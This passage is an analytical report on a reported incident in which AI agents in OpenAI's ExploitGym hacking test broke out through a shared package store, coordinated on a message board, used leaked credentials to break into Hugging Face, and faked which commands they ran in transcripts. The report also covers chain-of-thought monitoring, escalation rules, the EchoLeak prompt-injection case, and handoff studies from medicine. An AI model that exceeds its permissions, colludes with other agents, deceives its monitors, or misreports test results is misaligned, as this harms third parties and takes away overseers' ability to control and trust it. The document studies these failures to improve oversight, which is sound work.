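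The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store that they all shared. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

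| Date | Who knew what | How they treated it | What they fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI has not said | No fix reported |
| 27 June | On-call responders had traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board | A real event that did not require stopping the test | No fix reported |
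| 5–6 July | Incident leaders knew of an administrator-level break-in, but not of the board or its significance | A security incident | The flaw, the shared credential and the damaged service |
| 17 July | Staff knew that somebody had hacked Hugging Face | A possible exposure of OpenAI's own data | Nothing yet |
| 19–20 July | Responders found the agents' activity and linked it to Hugging Face | Unexpected model behaviour, then a company-wide emergency | They blocked ExploitGym and cut off the agents' network access |

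### A sighting during training

Agents had been leaving stray files in Artifactory, a package store, since at least 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes there and began to write their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

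By 26 May, agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them. That day, agents on another task used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the second incident was connected to the July attack, but it was a very similar near miss.

Around that time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told, so outsiders can't tell whether these findings were dropped or overruled.

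The delay did more harm than it would have with an ordinary software bug, because a bug usually stays the same during six weeks in a tracker and these models were still learning. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of them for completing tasks by exploiting their surroundings, which makes a model more likely to do so again. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their environment more and more often, and serious unauthorised exchanges, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The agents that built a new board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. In late May, a fixer could still have paused the training or changed what it rewarded. By July, OpenAI was testing a model that had probably already learned to exploit its surroundings.

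### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's internal research network for openings. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The alert worked, and people correctly identified where the activity came from and the two most important things about it. They seem to have missed something serious, because agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before and responders reported evidence of this only on 5 July. Even so, they already knew enough to justify a pause, so detection was not what failed.

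OpenAI has not given the on-call staff's reasons. They may have expected the agents to behave like hackers because ExploitGym is a hacking test. A network scan from an unknown source would alarm any security team. Once the team knows that the scan came from a test, it can easily think that the scan has been explained, even though the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems instead of the software they had been told to attack.

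The people who gave the advice knew about the board, so the advice was not a handoff loss. They may have underrated what they saw, or understood the danger and accepted it. The loss came eight days later, when different people were leading the response to an incident in the same service and did not know what the June responders had found.

### The repair of 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. When responders investigated the next day, they found accounts and add-ons that no employee had authorised. They took the service offline, closed the flaw, removed the credential that all the agents shared and restricted the requests agents could make. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the flaw the same day.

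The responders worked quickly and competently on the problem they knew about. Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC), agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time by putting messages in folder names. They had lost their old route and notes, and replaced both in about a day.

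### Hugging Face noticed first

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. The attack continued until 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's research network and eventually gained administrator control of part of it.

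Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The intruder was OpenAI's own software, but neither company seems to have realised this the next day, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, more than eight days after the first theft of secrets, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials because of its break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. Each company had part of the explanation, and they quickly worked out the rest once they compared their findings.

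### Did OpenAI fix the wrong thing?

Judging by its repairs, OpenAI may have mistaken a behavioural failure for an infrastructure fault. Everything that responders changed on 5 and 6 July was in or around Artifactory, and OpenAI reports no change to the models, their tasks or the monitoring of their reasoning. Fixing the vulnerability and changing the passwords will often keep a human hacker out of a server. But in this case, OpenAI itself started more agents of the same kind two days later and gave them the same test.

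Some features of the test encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. OpenAI could have removed them on 6 July and taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat. But to think of that fix, someone first had to ask why the agents had attacked Artifactory.

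Still, the July responders treated the event as a security incident rather than just an outage, and they revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently knew agents were involved. They apparently did not know that agents from separate runs were working together. An agent that attacks a package store by itself has gone too far in a hacking test, but when agents leave each other tools and passwords, their progress can outlast any single run, so ending one run does not end the attack.

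A more drastic infrastructure repair might also have worked. On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access for the agents and later removed Artifactory from their environment. If it had done this two weeks earlier, the agents would probably have behaved just as badly inside their sandboxes but had much more trouble reaching Hugging Face. Retraining the model would have taken longer, and nobody could have been sure that it had worked.

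There was also a quicker way to change the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Using these in July would have conflicted with the test's purpose of measuring the models' abilities without such restraints. Leaders who didn't know about the board could not weigh this trade-off properly.

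The classification therefore mattered mostly because it made a narrow repair look sufficient. Someone who thought the problem was a flaw in Artifactory could reasonably restart the tests once the flaw was fixed. But agents had been cooperating to get around their restrictions since May, and anyone who knew this would have expected them to look for another flaw.

### What outside investigators could check

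OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models free of charge for the analysis. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the main July board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

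About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% joined. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct strings, but thought that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI's shorter account also acknowledges that the agents were worried about such a check. Someone fixing the problem who knew only that the agents were after answers might hide the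 answers better, which would do little about agents that already had them.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These were small trials, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means that the visible set-up steps kept the record usable. A rater can't assume that an agent with enough control over its environment has left the log accurate.

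The investigation could not establish who had known what. OpenAI set the period it covered as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned remedies, although METR had previously proposed that investigations like this one examine how the behaviour arose in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the alert of 27 June, but its source is OpenAI's technical report.

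OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is probably true in outline, since a company has little reason to invent an alert that its staff failed to act on. But it does not explain what the May team did next, why the June responders let the test continue or who approved the restart in July. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ in tone. In the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter account they "should have".

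Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Outside testers in China described a cruder form of the same problem to Ren and colleagues, which arose when a client's goodwill mattered to the testers' employer.

### The new escalation rules

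OpenAI's diagnosis is that agents can misbehave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Responding may take people from alignment, safety, security and model training, who otherwise work in separate teams. In August, OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan:

- Severity levels would determine which behaviours staff must escalate and how they must respond.
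- Both automated alerts and employees' own sightings would go through triage.
- The plan would specify which teams have to take part.
- It would also make clear who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

With these in place before the attack, the team that saw the board in May would have had a route for reporting it. The June responders would have had a severity rule to apply, because the planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. In July, a named person would have had to approve the restart.

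That person could still have approved it without knowing about the board. None of the announced changes explicitly requires an incident leader to search for earlier findings about the same system, though this would be simple to add. On 5 July, searching the previous month's alerts for "Artifactory" might have been enough, if the June responders had written down what they found.

A trigger for coordination between agents is also based on a past incident, so the next novel failure may not match anything on the list. OpenAI plans to run audits that look for failures its existing tests don't cover, but raters will still need a way to judge the severity of what the audits find.

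The most concrete change is to urgent alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning. The most serious ones now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The rule also protects the person on call, who no longer has to make a personal decision to delay an important test.

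The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, then broke out of a container and took control of the machine it ran on. A pause at about 12:35 would probably have prevented both, but the 30-minute rule as OpenAI describes it might not have applied, because the alert came from a security tool. Staff also need a reliable way to find and stop everything that is running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model's family had shut down, but it then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

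Whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June depends on what "false positive" means. The scan had happened, so the alert was true in the ordinary sense. But someone could also call an alert false because the activity seems harmless, and under that reading the June responders could have let the run continue. OpenAI could close this gap by letting staff continue a run only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it beforehand. Nobody had authorised the agents to communicate through Artifactory.

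The rule could also become unworkable if there are too many alerts. ExploitGym ran with tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, all behaving well, a monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in 10,000 would interrupt staff about three times. At one in 100, it would raise 300 false alarms, which would take 150 hours to check at half an hour each. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false alarm rate for this kind of testing.

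### Would better monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack.

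The timing is plausible. Agents started the new board about two and a half days before Hugging Face's servers first exposed any secrets, and over 50 agents had joined within a few hours. They were also open in their reasoning. One described using leaked credentials against Hugging Face and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." A responder would find that statement harder to dismiss than a network scan.

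But OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight. While investigating the incident, it improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor improved in this way should do well on the same incident, so its performance there is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. A better test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor.

Later models may also be harder to monitor. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, mentions that Korbak had been investigating why chain-of-thought monitoring works less well on the company's newer Astra-class models. A monitor that could easily detect the July agents' intentions from their reasoning might miss similar intentions in their successors.

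The bigger problem with the claim is that OpenAI's staff received an alert about two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Another alert a day or two before the breach would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently. For this incident, the rule about pausing looks more important than the extra monitoring.

More monitoring might have made a bigger difference at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic found Claude's four break-ins, described earlier, by searching transcripts of past tests. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story, says that Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed attacks their models had carried out without the companies' knowledge. If nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins when they happened, there was no finding to pass on. At OpenAI, people had seen the board and knew which test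 the agents came from, but the warning still did not reach those who restarted the tests.

### The warnings that executives answered

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about a related problem. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times, whose journalists had seen the messages, reported the exchange in an article carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed.

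The executives received the warning and gave a reason for not acting on it, so they seem to have overruled the finding. The word "ignored" in that headline is therefore not quite right.

In fairness to the executives, the employees were warning about a missing safeguard, and the executives may not have known of any failure it would have caught. Leaders of a fast-growing company probably hear about many missing safeguards, and newspapers seldom report warnings that no incident followed. But in late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. There is no sign that anyone connected that sighting to the emails. If someone had, the executives would have had to consider an actual failure in a model that few people were watching.

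OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when outside researchers report security flaws, according to 杨. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve faster. The employees' emails did reach the executives, which is consistent with his statement about internal channels. But his claim of prompt action is harder to reconcile with the Times report, in which researchers said that OpenAI had at first disregarded the flaws they found.

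Other employees had complained about security for years. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These complaints were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they are not direct evidence of how it monitored tests, but they suggest that the executives' answer to the two emails was not unusual. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that, in August, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure.

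The new escalation protocol depends partly on employees reporting what they see, and some may now be reluctant to. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that the dismissals and the way OpenAI handled them have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

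OpenAI says it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information and denies that it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are unsure what they may share with outside researchers could decide it is safer to say nothing. The dismissals also removed two people who had worked on the investigation of the July attack.

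## Which changes to handoffs have been tested

OpenAI has published no test of its new escalation rules, and no AI company seems to have published a test of any other change to how its teams pass on findings. Hospitals have done much more testing, mostly of the conversations in which doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. These studies are the strongest evidence that a better handoff can prevent mistakes, although they concern handoffs of patients rather than reports of failures.

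### I-PASS

The best-studied method, I-PASS, takes its name from the five things that the two doctors cover:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened so far and the current plan.
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points back and asks questions.

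*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the I-PASS handoff program with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Five days a week, a research nurse at each hospital read the patients' records and collected reports from staff. Two physicians then classified each event without knowing whether it came before or after the change. The physicians agreed on 70% of events, with a kappa of 0.47, the same as for the managers who used the newer AHRQ harm scale.

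| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (could be chance) |
| Adverse events nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 (could be chance) |

The last row serves as a check, because better communication should not reduce harm that nobody could have prevented. The rate of such harm barely changed. If the nurses had become less thorough in the second period, it would probably have fallen too. The handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

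But the study had no comparison group, so other changes at these hospitals could explain part of the improvement. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. Two hospitals had started with more than twice the error rate of any other. Measured against each hospital's own earlier rate, those two account for about two-thirds of the overall reduction, and the other seven together had about 12% fewer errors than before. I-PASS may help most where handoffs are worst, but an unusually high error rate can also fall on its own if whatever raised it was temporary.

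Besides a list of five headings, the doctors got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and feedback from senior doctors who watched their handoffs. The hospitals also ran a publicity campaign with posters and a logo. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts of the package mattered, so the study doesn't show that repeating a message back works by itself.

### Later studies of I-PASS

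Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and included many adult wards (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Major harms that doctors attributed to a bad handoff fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3.

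These harm figures are weaker evidence than those from 2014, because they come from a survey that asked the trainee doctors how many of their patients a bad handoff had harmed. The doctors knew they had been through a programme to improve handoffs, and the survey's response rate was 58.6%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

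Shahian's medical journal editorial *I-PASS handover system* describes two randomised trials by other teams that found no significant benefit to patients. In the first, six children's intensive care units in Argentina switched to I-PASS at different times, in random order. Handoffs improved, but there were 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error runs from 26% fewer events to 34% more. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but its result is hard to reconcile with the 30% reduction in the 2014 study.

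The second trial covered eight intensive care units at two American teaching hospitals. Doctors reported that a poor handoff had left them unprepared for 10.2% of shifts before the new method and 7.2% with it. Patients did not leave intensive care any sooner or spend less time on ventilators.

Shahian still calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming". Intensive care units are among the most careful parts of a hospital, so there may be little room for improvement, and a handoff is only one of many things that affect a patient. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which reviewed ten studies of I-PASS and its variants, rates the evidence of benefit to patients as only moderate and notes that nearly all of it comes from the method's developers. AHRQ suggests that other teams may have found less benefit because they measured outcomes that a handoff hardly affects, such as length of stay. This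 is a reasonable explanation for the American trial but not for the Argentine one, which measured preventable harm directly. I-PASS very probably improves what doctors tell each other and probably prevents some errors, but another hospital can't count on a 30% reduction in preventable harm.

AHRQ's review also includes evidence that a new form may not be enough. In a trial of a different checklist, seven German intensive care wards gave doctors a tablet and brief instructions, and found no difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. When researchers trained staff to use SBAR, another popular structure for medical conversations, large improvements in how closely people followed it occurred only in classrooms, while improvements in real clinical settings were small to moderate.

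### What could carry over to model failures

Raters have less reason than doctors to take in a handoff carefully, because a rater who misunderstands a ticket may never find out. A doctor who takes over a patient becomes responsible for that patient at once, and will be on the ward if a misunderstanding causes trouble. However, people at an AI company probably hand over most findings in written tickets without ever speaking to each other, which leaves more room for improvement than there was in Argentina's intensive care units.

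Three parts of I-PASS look easy to copy. The first is to begin with severity. A red-teamer would say how bad the failure would be if it were real and, separately, how sure they are that it is real. The rater might disagree, but would no longer have to judge severity without knowing the red-teamer's view.

Contingency plans would help with findings that nobody can settle yet. The observers in the 32-hospital study looked for "if this happens, do that" plans, and the share of spoken handoffs with good ones rose from 29% to 78%. For a strange model failure, the plan might be "if a second team sees this, stop the run". The person who understands the danger best decides in advance, so whoever is on call later doesn't have to work it out alone. With a note like this from OpenAI's responders in June, the people who repaired Artifactory in July could have known to look for a message board.

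Repeating the message back is the most promising of the three, because it can reveal a loss while the finder is still there to correct it. Shahian points out that pilots, soldiers and nuclear plant operators do this routinely, while doctors seldom did before I-PASS. If a rater repeated the finding back as "the agent misreported a test result", the red-teamer could reply that the real worry was invented evidence. A form records only what the finder wrote, so it can't show whether the rater understood it.

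Structured handoffs can also do harm. *Patient handoff protocols* reports researchers' warning that staff who use a protocol sometimes pass on only the items it lists and leave out other valuable information. In their analysis of earlier studies, they counted 34 negative effects of protocols, including 12 errors caused by missing information, but still concluded that any protocol seems better than none. PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) likewise notes that omissions can persist after hospitals standardise their handoffs. A standard form for AI model failures is especially likely to miss details of novel ones, because whoever designed it did not know about them. Any such form should therefore include a question about anything the other questions don't cover.

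### Telling reporters what happened

There is much less evidence about feedback to the people who file reports. Of 23 healthcare reporting systems described in the medical literature by the late 2000s, over 90% sent newsletters or similar general advice, but only 39% told the person who filed a report what happened as a result. These systems were probably better than average, because all 23 were said to use reports to improve care.

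Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had one of the stricter procedures. A safety team gave each problem an owner and a deadline, tracked overdue work, and closed the matter only after telling the person who reported it what the hospital had done. Safety managers from aviation, shipping, rail and energy also recommend talking with reporters, partly because reporters can supply missing details and say whether a proposed fix would work in practice.

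This is sensible advice, but it comes more from experience than from experiments. Some writers have suggested that good feedback and other support can raise reporting as much as tenfold, but nobody has properly compared different kinds of feedback. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer failures. For an AI company, the best argument for feedback is that it lets the person who found a failure object if the fix is too narrow, which would be useful even if reporting didn't increase.

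### Weak recommendations

Even a thorough investigation may recommend something that won't work. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) examined all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert graded the 1,137 recommendations by how likely they were to be effective and to last, and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 165 of the analyses (72%), no recommendation was strong. The most common recommendations were to revise a policy or document and to train staff.

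The grades are predictions, so some of the weak recommendations may have worked. But 106 analyses from a hospital elsewhere showed a similar pattern. Training was the most common of their 731 proposed solutions, at 20%, and the same types of incident kept recurring after the hospital had analysed them. In Estonia, too, Uibu and colleagues found that every planned response to a mistake with blood products targeted staff, mostly with reminders or training.

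None of these figures says how many recommendations anyone carried out, so the Ninewells audit is still the best guide to that.

Adding "always report test results honestly" to the hypothetical coding agent's instructions would be a weak repair, like a reminder to staff. A stronger repair would have the software attach the real test output to every report, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's description. This would work whether the agent had invented the result or copied it from an earlier run, but it would not stop the agent from inventing other kinds of evidence.

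Hibbert and colleagues also suggest that hospitals look for themes across the information they already have instead of investigating similar incidents one at a time. For an AI company, that would mean handling reports of the same familiar failure together and spending the time saved on reports unlike any others.

### Choosing what to investigate in England

Under the Serious Incident Framework, hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) reserved full investigations for incidents that counted as serious. Since autumn 2023, all NHS trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, have had to follow the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) instead. Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, describe its aim as learning how the whole system of care produces incidents, rather than blaming individuals as hospitals had tended to do. PSIRF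 covers near misses as well as harm, and a trust can now concentrate on the incidents it expects to learn most from, even if others did more damage.

This approach suits novel model failures much better than a severity threshold does. An agent that deceives its grader could rank near the top of a list of things the company doesn't understand, even if it has harmed nobody.

Changing practice may be harder than rewriting the rule, however. According to *Powerless or Powerful*, the old framework already defined a serious incident as one with grave consequences or one where "the potential for learning is so great" that it deserves extra resources. Hospitals could therefore have investigated instructive near misses under the old rule. Couto and Welch report a general consensus that the old framework did not actively encourage learning, which suggests that the learning criterion had little effect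 in practice.

In HSSIB's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation*, an investigator at HSSIB, England's national investigator of healthcare safety, says that staff like the new framework, PSIRF, and strongly support looking at systems and involving the people affected. The investigator also calls for more attention to resources and to putting the framework into practice. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* cites a recent review of mental healthcare that found little research on whether investigations of this kind lead to improvements. The Health Research Authority's *Evaluation of PSIRF Implementation* describes a year-long evaluation of how trusts have adopted the framework.

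An AI company that copied the English approach would also need people to judge how much they could learn from a finding. Raters disagree about severity even with a written scale, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more about how much they can learn.

### Reports and investigations designed for AI

Proposals for AI companies have focused on what a report should contain and who should receive it. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms differ widely, and since 2025 they have called for standard flaw reports and proper channels for disclosing them. Several companies already have forms and bounty programmes, but no evidence so far shows that a particular form leads to more repairs.

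*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list for agents. It separates what should go into a report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it, because full logs may contain private data or trade secrets.

| | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The relevant parts of the log, with private details removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning, with times |
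| System | The exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and seed, and links to public documentation | Training data and methods, test results, and a record of what changed in each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

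A company has to keep this data long enough for someone to investigate the report. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a customer's complaint waits six weeks for triage, the evidence for it could already be deleted. Companies may keep records of internal tests for longer, but a simple safeguard for any report is to make filing it stop the deletion of the log.

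The list follows from a theory about causes. Ezell and colleagues look for problems in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in how the agent handled the task. They divide the last group into failures to observe, understand, decide and act, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. For the invented finding, this gives four possibilities. The agent may have never received the crash message, mistaken an old result for a new one, claimed success despite having the right information, or meant to rerun the tests and failed to. Only the third is clearly an alignment failure, and each of the four needs a different repair.

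Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on one real case, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Using public information, they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. The case is good evidence that public reports leave out important information, but it doesn't show that the proposed reports would lead to better repairs, because nobody outside Microsoft had the missing logs.

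METR has proposed going further, with companies logging their incidents and independent investigators examining the serious ones. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly tested the use of independent investigators. It changed the explanation of why the agents attacked, which affects what a good fix would be, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope. One investigation also can't show how well the proposal would work at a company that didn't want the publicity.

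An incident log would be cheaper than outside investigators and might improve handoffs inside a company more, because whoever leads the response to an incident could search it for earlier problems. But the log would help only if people recorded events that seemed minor at the time, and the hospital audits suggest that many won't.

### When AI agents do the repairs

AI agents can now do part of the fixer's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

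Someone had already defined all ten failures well enough to measure them. A new finding lacks such a definition, and creating one can take longer than the repair. Quick repairs could therefore leave ill-defined failures further behind, or they could give people time to work on them.

Suppose a team of fixers has 60 hours a week. Each week it receives ten familiar findings, which take five hours each, and two novel ones, which take 25 hours each. If the team does the familiar work first, it has ten hours left, too few to finish either novel one. If agents cut the familiar repairs to one hour each, the team has 50 hours left, enough for both novel findings.

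But the company may not leave those hours free. If automated tests start to produce 50 familiar findings a week instead of ten, the team is back to ten spare hours. It would complete five times as many repairs as before, which would look like an improvement to a manager who counted only repairs, but it would get no further with the novel findings.

Automation may also change a finding before it reaches the fixer. If agents can fix any problem that has a score, a rater has a strong reason to narrow "the agent invents evidence when a tool fails" to "the agent misreports crashed test suites", which is easy to score. The agents would then lower that score, and the company might never return to the broader problem.

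The optimistic case is still strong. Once defining a failure is the only slow step, a company has good reason to put its best people on it, and a finder who can turn a strange event into a good test can expect a quick response. Chen and colleagues' results are for small models, so repairs to the largest models may remain slow for now. A company that wants fast repairs without neglecting findings that have no test yet could reserve a fixed share of its fixers' time for those findings, and report their repairs separately from repairs of failures that already had tests.

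### The invented finding as a handoff note

The note below applies these lessons to the finding from the opening example, which reached the fixer only as "agent misreported test result". The company details are also invented.

| Part of the note | What it contains |
|---|---|
| What happened | The test suite crashed halfway through, and the agent reported that every test had passed. |
| Severity if real | High, because engineers accept code on the strength of these reports. No harm so far: the red-teamer caught the claim before anyone relied on it. |
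| Confidence | Unconfirmed. The agent described the crash honestly in four reruns. The failure rate is unknown: four clean reruns are compatible with any rate up to about 53%. |
| Possible explanations | The agent made the result up, or it repeated a genuine pass from an earlier run. The log may show which. |
| Wider worry | The agent may invent evidence whenever a tool fails. |
| What doesn't fit the form | The code itself may work. A working repair would not make the false report harmless. |
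| Evidence | Attached by software: all five logs and closing messages, the model version, instructions, settings, tool output and a copy of the files. Nobody deletes these until the finding closes. |
| Actions | By Thursday, the rater searches for other reports of invented tool output and names a fixer. The fixer reruns the original task unchanged, including the crash. |
| If, then | If another team has seen something similar, link the reports and tell the head of safety. If the reruns are clean, keep the finding open as unconfirmed. If a repair works for crashed tests, try a failed web search and a missing file too. |
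| Read-back | The rater writes the concern in their own words, and the red-teamer corrects it before the rater sets a severity. The fixer does the same before starting work. |
| Closing | The red-teamer sees the retest results first and can object in writing. |

The evidence for these parts is uneven. The severity statement, actions, contingencies and read-back come from I-PASS, and researchers have tested them only together and only in patient handoffs. The attachments match what software developers say they need. The wider worry and the question about what doesn't fit are meant to address losses described in this report, but have not been tested.

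The note is also longer than most people will want to write about a minor failure, such as a rude reply. Software can fill in the evidence, which leaves about 200 words to write, but read-backs take up two people's time. A company could use a short form for familiar failures and the full note for failures that fit no category or would be serious if real.

It could also test whether the note works by using the full note for a randomly chosen half of its novel findings, and the ordinary ticket for the rest, for a few months. Each fixer would write down what they thought the finder had been worried about, and someone who didn't know which form the fixer had received would compare that answer with the finder's own account. The test would measure misunderstandings because they are probably common enough to show a difference in a few months, while serious incidents are too rare.
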